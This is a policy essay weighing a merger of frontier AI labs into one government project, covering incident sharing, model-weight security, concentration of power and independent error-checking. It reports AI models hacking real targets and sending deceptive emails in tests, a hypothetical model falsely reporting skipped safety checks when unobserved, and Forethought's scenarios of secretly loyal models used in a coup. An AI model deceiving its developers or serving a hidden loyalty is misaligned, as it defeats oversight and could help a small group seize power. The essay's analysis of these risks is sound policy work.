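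On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had found a similar case involving its models. The same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 actions that models from the two labs had taken against real people and organisations during its tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The models had created fake identities on the programming site GitHub and sent deceptive emails.

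Within two weeks, one lab's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to find a fault it had missed for about three months. This is strong evidence that sharing information about incidents works. It also shows a limit of compulsory reporting, because no rule could have made Anthropic report the fault in April, when it did not discover it until July.

### What a rule can and cannot extract

A government can demand documents such as test logs, incident reports and safety plans, and punish a lab that files them late, but it can't easily make the lab's staff speak candidly. The most useful early warning is often a researcher's suspicion that something is odd, which may never be written down. If regulators or competitors might see every written doubt, managers will encourage staff to write down less.

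The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will tell each other less if sharing information exposes them to regulatory reporting duties. The Forum is an industry body and probably favours voluntary sharing anyway, but aviation officials reached a similar conclusion. When the US aviation regulator began collecting pilots' reports of near-accidents in 1975, it soon handed the work to NASA, which could not punish anyone. NASA removes the names, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An AI scheme could copy this by protecting labs from fines, and perhaps from lawsuits, over what they report. But victims might then lose a way to hold a careless lab to account.

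Skill is even harder to extract. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found no laboratory that had succeeded from written sources alone, without contact with people who had already built one. Training a frontier model probably involves a lot of similar know-how, such as when to abandon a run that seems to be going badly. To spread it, a government would have to move people between labs, and companies would have reason to hold back their best people, as in research consortia.

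Lawmakers have mostly proposed permitting sharing rather than requiring it. A Senate bill would protect labs that exchange information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The bill would cover the first two rows of the first table fairly well, but it would do little to make a lab share a valuable alignment method that it preferred to sell.

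### If the project were classified

A single project would solve some of these problems, because researchers from former competitors would work for the same employer. They could compare failed experiments, examine the weights of unreleased models and stop repeating each other's work. But the government would probably classify much of what they did. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify national-security information that the government owns, controls or pays others to produce. The order could apply to almost everything in a state project, although it applies to little of what a private lab knows.

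Some safety research would benefit from secrecy. Nobody can safely publish a full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen, so labs now keep such results to themselves or share them with a few others. Researchers with security clearances could discuss these results in detail, along with intelligence about who was trying to steal the models.

Researchers outside a classified project would lose a great deal. Anthropic publishes tools for finding misbehaviour in models, such as the auditing program Petri, and has released software that automates some alignment research. It also lets outsiders check its conclusions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from its models' own misaligned actions to be very low but not negligible, and the company published an independent review of the report by METR, an organisation that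 evaluates AI models. A classified project could give METR's staff security clearances, but they could not tell the public what they found. Many foreign researchers could not get clearance at all. University researchers could still study openly available models, but those would fall further behind the project's models.

Cryptography offers a precedent for both sides. In 1974, IBM engineers designing what became the US government's standard cipher discovered a powerful way to break ciphers. The National Security Agency already knew the method and asked them to keep it secret. They strengthened their own design against it. Academic researchers did not publish the method until about 1990. In the meantime, designers elsewhere produced ciphers that it could break, including one from Japan's telephone company.

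Secrecy about alignment could be worse, because a badly aligned model built abroad might also harm the country that kept the secret. Safety research might still benefit from classification in a short emergency, if the most dangerous models and many of the best researchers were inside the project. Over several years it would probably suffer, because outside researchers would fall behind and foreign labs would repeat mistakes the project had already understood.

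### A worked case

Engineers who use their lab's unreleased model to write software might notice that it sometimes reports running safety checks that it skipped, and does so more often when the context suggests nobody will look. Rival labs train their models in similar ways, so theirs may do the same.

If the labs are separate and no reporting law applies, the lab's managers hear about the behaviour within days and can decide to tell nobody else. They could instead warn the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, or describe the behaviour publicly when they release the model. The Hugging Face attack became public quickly because the victim announced it, but when a model deceives only its own developers, there is no outside victim to report it.

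California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, already requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. A developer could therefore have grounds to argue that it need not report. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027, so rivals might not learn anything useful.

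A law that forced labs to share could require the state to pass one lab's warning to the others within a week, leaving out how that lab trained its model. The other labs would then have the warning 22 days after the discovery. Anthropic published its own findings nine days after OpenAI's admission. At that pace, the other labs might know within about a month of the discovery whether their models had the same fault.

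In a classified project, the other teams could hear within days and start examining the weights immediately, if their clearances covered that work. Outsiders would wait much longer, because under the 2009 order, information normally stays classified for ten years if officials cannot set an earlier date.

| Who learns of it | Separate labs, no reporting law | Compulsory reporting and a duty to warn rivals | One classified project |
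|---|---|---|---|
| The government | When the lab chooses, if ever | Within 15 days | Within days |
| Other American developers | When the lab chooses, if ever | Within 22 days | Within days, if cleared |
| Independent researchers and the public | On publication, if ever | Up to a year or more, in summary | Possibly after ten years |
| Foreign labs | On publication, if ever | Up to a year or more, in summary | Possibly after ten years, unless officials warn them or someone leaks it |

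The project's leaders could shorten the wait by publishing a description of the behaviour without the training details. An official would have to approve the release, and officials are much more likely to get into trouble for revealing too much than for revealing too little.

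## Protecting model weights and secrets

Officials would have good reason to restrict what left a joint project, because foreign intelligence services would be trying to steal its work. Supporters of a merger argue that the state could guard one project better than several companies can guard themselves. The harm from a theft would depend on what the thief took.

### What a thief would gain

A thief could run stolen weights at once, without the lab's safeguards, but the copy would lose value as the lab built better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that training methods can stay useful for longer, because they can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer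 that stole two years of progress could get the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. It would still need chips and engineers to use the stolen methods, so they are most valuable to a country that already has both.

Stolen research plans would show a rival which approaches had failed and when the project expected its next model, though the rival could not build anything directly from them. Knowing the schedule would help the rival time its own release or an act of sabotage. A rival might also learn that the project was about to pause for safety reasons, and decide to speed up.

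Weights are the easiest of these to guard because they fill a very large file, which a lab can keep on a few servers. If special hardware allowed only one megabit of data per second to leave those servers, copying a one-terabyte file would take about three months. Experts disagree about whether such limits would work without hampering legitimate use. The limits would not protect a training method, which an engineer can memorise. Lab researchers interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, believed that an expert could explain some methods in ten minutes, and that a single such method might make training ten times more efficient.

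### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. These levels have become the usual scale for AI labs.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
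| SL3 | A criminal gang or a disloyal employee | Ten experts for several months, with up to $1 million; an employee has less money but more access |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a standard operation | 100 experts for a year, with up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top cyber power on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 experts for years, with up to $1 billion |

RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A joint project would need SL5, since rivals would surely make it a priority target. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level, and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives a first set of detailed requirements, with a target date of 2028 or 2029.

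The labs are well short of this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after a breach at Anthropic in April 2026, puts them at roughly SL3. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most were still finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3, and a few were starting on SL4. She also said that researchers sometimes kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's benchmark forbids at SL2 and above. These are outsiders' estimates, because labs do not publish their security level.

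Recent break-ins by groups that were not state agencies suggest that an SL3 rating may overstate current security. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. In September, researchers reached OpenAI's algorithmic secrets.

### Is one project easier to protect?

When three labs work separately, a spy can target whichever has the weakest network, staff or suppliers. A merged project could spend a single large security budget on protecting one system. The state could also contribute resources no company has, such as intelligence about planned attacks and legal powers to investigate suspected spies.

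But a spy who got into the merged project could find everything in one place. Suppose that a thief has a 10 percent chance each year of robbing any one of three labs, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one lab loses its secrets is

1 − 0.9³ = 27 percent.

Suppose three labs each face an independent 10 percent risk of theft. If they all know much the same things, one theft does about as much damage as three, so merging them improves security as long as the merged project's risk is below 27 percent. If each lab knows completely different things, a theft from the merged project does three times as much damage as a theft from one lab, so its risk must be below 10 percent. The leading labs train their models in similar ways, so the first case is probably closer to the truth, which favours a merger. But merging could also raise the risk of theft, because a foreign agency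 that had been dividing its hackers among three labs could send them all after one project.

Rose Hadshar, who with Tom Davidson wrote Forethought's note on a merger, debated these points with readers. One reader thought a single project would be easier to defend because, for example, its security staff would have to check only one set of software libraries. Hadshar agreed that this would be true if total resources stayed the same. But she expected that a government merging the labs to beat China would also expand them. If three labs with 100 employees each became a project with 1,000, for example, the project would have more people who could leak secrets than the three labs combined.

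They also disagreed about China's motives. The reader argued that better security would discourage Chinese theft by making it harder. Hadshar replied that it would discourage weaker thieves more than China, which is unusually capable. Hadshar added that Chinese leaders would take a merger as a sign that Washington considered AGI decisive, so they might try harder to steal the weights and start sooner, before the project's defences were ready. The reader pointed out that early theft would do less harm because the models would be weaker. Hadshar accepted this but was not confident that strong security would be in place before models became dangerous.

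Another critic said that several labs would be only as secure as the weakest one. Hadshar thought a merged project would probably be more secure, but that this mattered less than whether each lab was secure enough. She expected the US government to be able to provide SL4, and perhaps SL5, for two to five projects.

Her estimate is plausible for SL4. Much of the work, such as designing secure hardware and writing standards, needs doing only once, and several labs could then share the results. The government already helps protect many defence contractors and more than one nuclear weapons laboratory. Her estimate is more doubtful for SL5, because nobody has achieved it and the specialists who could build it are scarce. If there were only enough of them for one site, that would be an argument for a merger. State protection can also fail, and RAND notes that hackers have badly breached several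 American intelligence agencies.

### The atomic spies

The Manhattan Project had military guards, secret sites and its own counter-intelligence staff, but the Soviet Union still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from more than one person.

| Spy | Job | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist with the British team, first in New York and then at Los Alamos | Work on uranium enrichment, then a detailed description of the plutonium bomb |
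| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos, aged 19 when he approached the Soviets | The principle of implosion, which set off the plutonium bomb |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Rough sketches of parts used to develop the implosion system |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety technician at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Dayton, Ohio | Information on materials production, including the polonium used in the bomb's trigger |

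General Groves's need-to-know rule, or compartmentalisation, did limit some losses. While Fuchs worked on enrichment in New York, he did not know where the government would build the full-scale plant and guessed Georgia or Alabama, according to his courier, Harry Gold. Greenglass made parts without fully understanding the weapon.

Compartmentalisation failed where the work required people to share information. Scientists at Los Alamos, including Fuchs and Hall, could talk freely. Because the two men knew some of the same things, Soviet officials could check their reports against each other. Koval's job created a different weakness because he had to visit many parts of his site to measure radiation. Safety auditors in a joint AI project would need similarly wide access.

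The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. A congressional committee estimated in 1951 that spies had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. Historians often suggest one to two years, although David Holloway thought that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952, which implies a saving of two or three years. Even with the stolen design, the Soviets had to obtain uranium, which was scarce, and build reactors to make plutonium. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet project, kept the intelligence from most of his scientists and used it to check their work, so they repeated much of the research.

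The Soviets needed four years to turn a stolen design into a bomb, but stolen weights would be useful much sooner. A theft that saved China even one year would erase the current American lead.

The atomic case is poor evidence that merging labs makes secrets safer, but it doesn't prove the opposite. Nobody knows how many secrets separate companies would have lost. The best-placed spies were volunteers who acted largely out of political conviction, and they might have found a way to help Moscow wherever they worked. The case does suggest that a project's most open and productive site will also be the most valuable to a spy.

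### Compartments in an AI project

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the main defence for training methods. Their five security levels match RAND's. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. By the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and at the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff at the fifth level could also face travel restrictions and live on site.

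Strict compartments would undo much of the reason for pooling, because researchers often need ideas from several fields at once, and the project could end up resembling separate labs under one director. Without compartments, the project would be vulnerable to spies, as Los Alamos was, and many more people would be in a position to leak its secrets.

AI assistants also create a problem that Groves did not have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with access to a lab's code could reveal restricted information to an employee who was not allowed to see it. If every team used the same assistant for research, it could end up with access to all the teams' information, which no employee would have. Giving each compartment its own assistant would prevent this, but those assistants could not combine results across teams.

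### Gladstone's warnings

The Gladstone study describes weaknesses that a joint project would inherit. In November 2024 its writers toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators. One operator judged that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable the facility, which was worth about $2 billion. The centre's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. The study omits how the attack would work but says that fixing the weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

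Many other problems would take longer to fix. Data centres depend on Chinese-made electrical parts, which a hostile government could tamper with before delivery. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights. He said managers had known about both for months and not fixed them. Researchers at one lab joked that theirs was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all its work.

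The study concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Readers cannot check this, because most interviewees are anonymous and the writers have blacked out many passages. If Chinese developers already had every American method, one might expect their models to be closer to the American ones, although a shortage of chips could explain the gap. The break-ins of 2026 support the claim that labs are poorly defended, which is easier to believe than the claim that China has stolen everything.

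Gladstone recommends building new data centres far from cities, with security designed in from the start, because existing ones probably cannot reach SL5. Intelligence agencies would help design them and brief the labs regularly on threats. Former special forces operators would look for weaknesses before construction finished. The intelligence specialists Gladstone consulted warned against splitting one computing cluster across distant sites, because spies could attack the links between them. This makes it harder to disperse the project's chips as a protection against sabotage.

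Most of these measures do not require a merger, and the study recommends that the government secure existing labs even if it never starts a national project. Its most contentious advice is that any joint project should run offensive operations against rival AI programmes from the beginning. These operations might expose some spies, but they would also make it nearly impossible to persuade China that the project existed to make AI safer.

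### Vetting the staff

A senior researcher at one leading lab told Gladstone that well over half of the lab's researchers were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. Former officials described how China's security services put pressure on people, sometimes including American citizens, through relatives or property in China. Gladstone's study calls for checks on family ties and travel, continuous monitoring of communications, and inspections of personal phones and laptops. It acknowledges that the project would lose technical talent by excluding people.

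Security vetting could deprive the project of many researchers. Many foreign-born researchers are American citizens, but a long investigation could still keep them out during the months when the project needed them most. Others would refuse the surveillance and join a company abroad. Gladstone wants faster background checks by private firms and wider use of an existing programme that gives foreign staff at national laboratories limited access to secrets. Limited access may be of little use to a researcher whose job is to improve the whole model.

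Birthplace is also a bad guide to loyalty. Of the four atomic spies in the table, only Fuchs was born abroad. Hall and Greenglass came from New York and Koval from Iowa. Fuchs had been a Communist in Germany, but British officials cleared him and the Americans accepted their judgement. The project also depended on immigrants such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. If the army had refused to employ foreign-born scientists, it would have kept out Fuchs, an important spy, but also many of the people who made the bomb possible.

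Excluding someone can also help a rival. In 1950 American officials withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because they suspected him of Communist ties. They let him leave for China in 1955, and he later led its missile programme.

Vetting files also need protection, because a spy could use them to find researchers with debts or vulnerable relatives. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

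### While the labs are merging

A merged project might be less secure than the separate labs for its first year or two. Engineers would connect networks built to different standards, copy weights between sites and give thousands of people access to unfamiliar systems. Security staff would struggle to tell intruders from new colleagues. Some employees would leave because they opposed the merger or failed the vetting, taking what they knew with them.

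If China has penetrated even one frontier lab, a hasty merger could give its spies a path to the others. The hotel company Marriott inherited a breach when it bought a rival, Starwood, in 2016. Hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since 2014, and Marriott did not discover them until 2018, by which time they had reached the records of hundreds of millions of guests.

A foreign government would have a strong reason to steal model weights and secrets before the new defences were in place, because it would know that theft was about to get harder. An AI security expert told Gladstone that reaching SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a centralised project with inadequate security could damage national security more than leaving the labs as they are.

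The government could reduce the danger by securing the labs before it merged them. Each lab would keep its own weights and methods until the new site was ready, while investigators searched every network for intruders and began vetting staff. Meanwhile, safety teams could start working together on material less valuable to a thief. Securing the labs first would postpone most of the benefits of pooling by a year or more, and a government in a hurry to beat China would be tempted to skip this step.

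## Who controls a single project

To keep out spies, a joint project would limit who could enter its sites, read its code or run its best models. The same limits would leave few people able to notice or stop a leader who misused the project.

### From a merger to unchecked power

Today a lab that misused its models would risk being exposed by its competitors, perhaps after they hired its unhappy staff, but a merger would remove those competitors.

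The project would also have a single chain of command. Several chief executives now decide separately which models to train and who may use them. After a merger, one director would make those decisions, and the president would probably make the important ones. An official who wanted a model for spying on political opponents would have to persuade or replace only a few people.

The official would still need many people to carry out the plan, including engineers to train the model and analysts to run it, and any of them might refuse or call a journalist. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 people, each with an independent 10 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. If AI did the work of 17 of them, the chance that the other three go along would be 73 percent. AI models can refuse orders too, but the project's leaders would decide whether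 to train them to do so.

Outsiders might never learn whose orders a secret project's models are trained to put first. Frontier labs publish some of their rules for model behaviour, partly because customers want to know what they are buying. A secret project could keep its best models for internal use and publish none of its rules.

Nobody would have to plan all this from the start. Officials could justify each change on grounds of security or efficiency, and a later leader could exploit the result.

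### Forethought's case against one project

Forethought judged a merger of Western AGI projects "probably net bad" mainly because of this danger, though it stressed its own uncertainty. Its argument depends on five premises, and a supporter of a merger could dispute any of them.

| Premise | Forethought's reason | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A merged project would have more power than any separate lab | It would hold the labs' combined resources and have no rival to expose it | One lab might pull far ahead without a merger |
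| Everyone else would have less access to advanced AI | A project without competitors has little reason to sell its best models soon or cheaply | A law could make it supply many companies |
| The project and the government would become less independent of each other | There is only one president, who can involve himself more deeply in one project than in several | Officials may become just as involved with separate labs |
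| Safeguards would not fully make up for this | Leaders can reverse a policy, whereas competing labs must sell their products to survive | Someone may design safeguards that leaders cannot remove |
| The benefits would not outweigh the danger | Governments could regulate and protect several labs | Regulation may fail, or AI may be more dangerous than Forethought thinks |

Forethought suggested ways to limit a merged project. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. But Forethought had seen no plan that seemed strong enough, and asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules.

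The last premise depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. The writers put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. If a merger would remove a third of that risk, it would lower a 9 percent risk by 3 percentage points and a 60 percent risk by 20. Someone who considers a permanent dictatorship as bad as an AI catastrophe should accept the merger only if it raises the risk of dictatorship by less than it lowers the risk of catastrophe. Two people could therefore agree on the first four rows and still disagree about merging the labs.

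### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines the most extreme outcome, a coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. They have been rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with AI would no longer need their cooperation to seize power.

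The simplest danger is AI that openly obeys one person. An army under pressure to deploy robots quickly might train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. In a crisis, the robots might then carry out an illegal order from the head of state that human soldiers would have refused.

A model could also have a secret loyalty: it would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him. He orders it to build a secret loyalty into every later model. The army buys equipment that runs on these models, and he eventually uses the army's robots to surround the White House.

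Finally, a few leaders might keep the most capable models to themselves. They could use them to hack military systems or design weapons in secret. They could also win elections with better propaganda and find legal ways to weaken the courts.

Forethought thinks a single project would make secret loyalties in AI models harder to find, since no outside auditor would understand AI as well as the project did. If there were several equally capable labs, models from different labs could monitor each other in sensitive jobs. If an army bought all its AI from one project, any hidden fault could be present in all its AI systems.

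These arguments describe what could happen, without a reliable estimate of how likely it is. They assume AI far more capable than the models of early 2025, and some scenarios also require governments to put it in charge of weapons. In experiments, researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but there is no known case of a secretly loyal model in government use. Forethought also considers the risk serious when several companies have similar models, so keeping the labs separate would not remove it.

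### Who controls the leading labs now

Supporters of a merger can reply that a few people already control frontier AI, and that voters chose none of them. For example, the shares Anthropic sold when it went public in November 2026 can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the other 50.1 percent belongs to a single share, which the seven founders hold through a jointly owned company. Each founder can give away 98 percent of their stock and keep a say over that vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share follows the public's vote. The share disappears if the jointly owned company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

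Anthropic's founders can elect only three directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose task is to keep the company to its public mission, elects a majority of the board. The trust has five seats, and the trustees fill vacancies themselves. According to the Chinese report *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four directors and let employees decide. The original design, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), also gives the trustees advance notice of certain important board actions.

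Seven founders and five trustees therefore choose nearly the whole board. They can check each other to some extent, but the public cannot remove any of them. Even so, this arrangement compares well with OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported in June on an academic paper in favor of Anthropic's structure, although a supermajority of investors could terminate it at that time.

A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, under terms that the company agreed with two state attorneys general in October 2025. Formal control has failed there before. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he was back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The staff had more power than the board because the company could not work without them, but they would lose that power if AI could do their jobs.

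Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of the shares. Elon Musk has shares with extra votes in SpaceX, which owns xAI.

The few people who control private AI developers compete with one another, and several are on bad terms. A merger would put their combined power in one organisation, possibly with some of the same people at the top.

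### Courts, elections and weak regulators

A government project would at least answer to the courts and to politicians whom voters can remove. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that courts can restrain an administration. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a federal ruling of 27 August 2026 that Anthropic's supply chain designation was unlawful retaliation.

However, Anthropic could bring that case only because it was independent. If the state had owned the company, its managers could hardly have refused the Pentagon's terms or sued their own superiors. Competition also limited the refusal's effect, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI.

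Several labs under weak oversight might leave people no freer than a single project would. The labs could all accept the same government demands, or one could use AI to improve its own models so quickly that the others became irrelevant. To prevent the second outcome, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader could also be required to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

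Only a capable government could enforce such rules, and a government that capable might also run a single project well. Forethought accepts that good versions of both arrangements depend on the government doing its job. But if the government does its job badly, some people outside it would still have the expertise and models to resist it if the labs were separate, which is a good reason to prefer separate labs to a single project.

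### The argument over public ownership

People on the left who favour public ownership have concerns besides safety. AI companies trained their models on the work of millions of people, most of whom received nothing for it. If AI replaces much human labour, income that now goes to workers could go to the companies' owners. Public ownership would let citizens share that income and vote out the people in charge. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent public stake belongs to this tradition.

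President Harry Truman used a similar argument about atomic energy. In *Letter to Senator McMahon* (1946), he called its benefits "the heritage of the people" and wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of material for bombs and reactors. He thought the disadvantages of a government monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own such material. But he wanted private companies to develop devices that used atomic energy, with compulsory licensing of patents.

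The free-market reply is that people discover which ideas work through competition, because nobody knows in advance. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer warns that if governments owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He also fears for free speech, because governments would control a technology that people use to communicate. He rejects partial government stakes as well as full nationalisation, and would rather address AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

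Thierer's argument is stronger against a merger than against public shareholding, since a merger would end the competition he values. It applies less to dangers to people who are not customers, which markets are slow to correct. The left-wing case does not require a merger, because the state could own half of each lab and let the labs compete for as long as it chose. But a government that owned half of every lab could later give them all the same orders, and the result would be close to a single project.

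### Soldiers or civilians: the fight of 1945 and 1946

In 1945, the United States had to decide who should control atomic energy, a dangerous technology it had developed in one secret project. Both sides of the debate accepted a government monopoly, so the debate is a better guide to who should run a merged AI project than to whether the government should create one.

In October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the first atomic energy bill, which War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have put part-time commissioners and a powerful administrator in charge of atomic energy. The administrator and his deputy could both have been serving military officers, and critics expected them to dominate the commissioners. People who broke the bill's secrecy rules could have gone to prison for ten years.

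Many of the scientists who had built the bomb were furious about the bill. According to Time's *The Guilty Men*, some talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. But Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that their leaders Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. A merged AI project could divide in the same way, with directors accepting terms that their researchers dislike.

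Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that would give control to five full-time civilians. General Groves objected to the bill's weak security provisions and the small role it gave the military. He also opposed leaving finished weapons in civilian hands, as Atomic Archive notes.

News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was considering McMahon's bill. Legislators responded by making all information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it existed, unless officials released it. They also created a military committee that could advise the civilian commission but not overrule it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016). The House wanted a military member on the commission itself, but the Senate successfully opposed this, Time reported.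 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

The scientists got civilian control but lost much of the openness they had wanted. A spying scandal while Congress was designing an AI project could easily have the same effect.

### What safeguards could block

Congress could split authority over a joint project, with one agency training the models and another deciding how to use them, so that a director could not build a model and turn it to his own purposes. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 divided control of nuclear weapons similarly. A civilian commission made them, and the armed forces received them only when the president ordered it. This division later weakened. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the commission kept almost the entire stockpile under Truman, but the military held nearly every weapon from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward. The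 Act itself allowed presidents to order the transfer.

A president could also put loyal people in charge of both AI agencies. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two members of independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissal. An agency that receives a copy of a model's weights can also retrain the model, so the split would work better if the weights never left the training agency's computers.

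Congress could expose secret programmes and cut off their money. In 1946 it set up a committee of nine senators and nine representatives, which the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". But the committee's members became close to the armed services and pressed for more weapons whichever party was in control. The committee could also block some decisions in advance. The Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, so to block a decision Congress would now have to pass a law, which the president could veto. An executive could also classify the project so tightly that only a few members of Congress knew what to ask. Judges could forbid an illegal use of AI, but only after someone with a right to sue found out about it.

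Giving several nations votes would make it harder for one government to turn the project against everyone else. Forethought's international design would let members set limits on the models' rules, such as a ban on loyalty to any single country or person. Forethought expects members to insist on checks because each would fear domination by the others. However, an American president could withdraw and seize the half of the project's chips located in the United States.

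Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in 1943 to share atomic research, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut the British off. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act, told Churchill in 1952 that it would not have passed if senators had seen the agreement. A Senate-approved treaty would be harder to abandon than a private promise between leaders.

Published rules for model behaviour would let outsiders check whether a model served the public or its bosses. Forethought recommends training models to obey the law, to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, and to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. It is hard to say what such a model should do in a constitutional crisis, when each side claims to be acting lawfully. A leader could also publish the rules and secretly train a version of the model without them. For their own research, labs already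 make versions with few safeguards. Forethought would therefore require several people to approve any use of such a version and others to review the records.

Auditors could look for hidden loyalties in the models. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A leader who wanted to defeat an audit would therefore restrict the auditors' access and call it a security measure, and might also show them a different model from the one in use. Auditors could detect a substitution by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights and checking it again later. But a matching fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the model since the first check, so the check would not detect a loyalty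 inserted during training.

The remaining proposal is to give Congress, the courts and both main parties the same AI models as the president. The president could not then monopolise the best legal and political advice, and opponents could use their own copies to look for flaws in his plans. Forethought would share most strategic abilities widely but restrict military ones and have several public bodies oversee their development.

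Even with a formal right to equal access, Congress could get much less than the executive. The executive could give Congress last year's model, or the current one with a thousandth of the computing power. A model secretly loyal to the president could give the president's opponents bad advice. Congress would be safer with its own computers and technical staff, and with at least one model from an independent developer. It would be in the best position to demand these before a merger, when it could still refuse to fund the project.

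## How errors are caught in one project

A joint project could cause a disaster even if nobody abused its power, because its staff might overlook a flaw in a model. A merger would reduce the number of organisations that could make a fatal mistake, but also the number of independent teams looking for one.

### Careless labs and shared blind spots

Suppose that five labs each have a 5 percent chance of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

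1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 percent.

A single project that was as careful as one of these labs would have a 5 percent chance.

Suppose a team checking a model misses a dangerous flaw 30 percent of the time. If three independent teams check the model, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, compared with 30 percent for a project with only one team.

Labs that use similar methods will not make independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same faulty test, they may all release dangerous models. In the middle column below, a common cause like this accounts for half of each lab's or team's chance of failure.

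| | Independent mistakes | Half from a common cause | Identical mistakes, or a single project |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five labs causes a catastrophe | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| All three teams miss the flaw | 2.7% | 15% | 30% |

The more similar the labs' methods are, the weaker the arguments both for and against a merger, because merging does less to reduce the risk of a careless release and gives up less independent checking.

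Separate labs also can't prevent each other's mistakes unless they see each other's models before release, which they mostly don't. In a joint project, three teams could check every model before release, and any of them could block it. If one model in six had a catastrophic flaw and each team missed 30 percent of such flaws, a single team would leave the 5 percent risk assumed above. Three teams whose misses were independent would reduce it to less than 0.5 percent. If half of each team's misses had a common cause, the risk would still be 2.6 percent.

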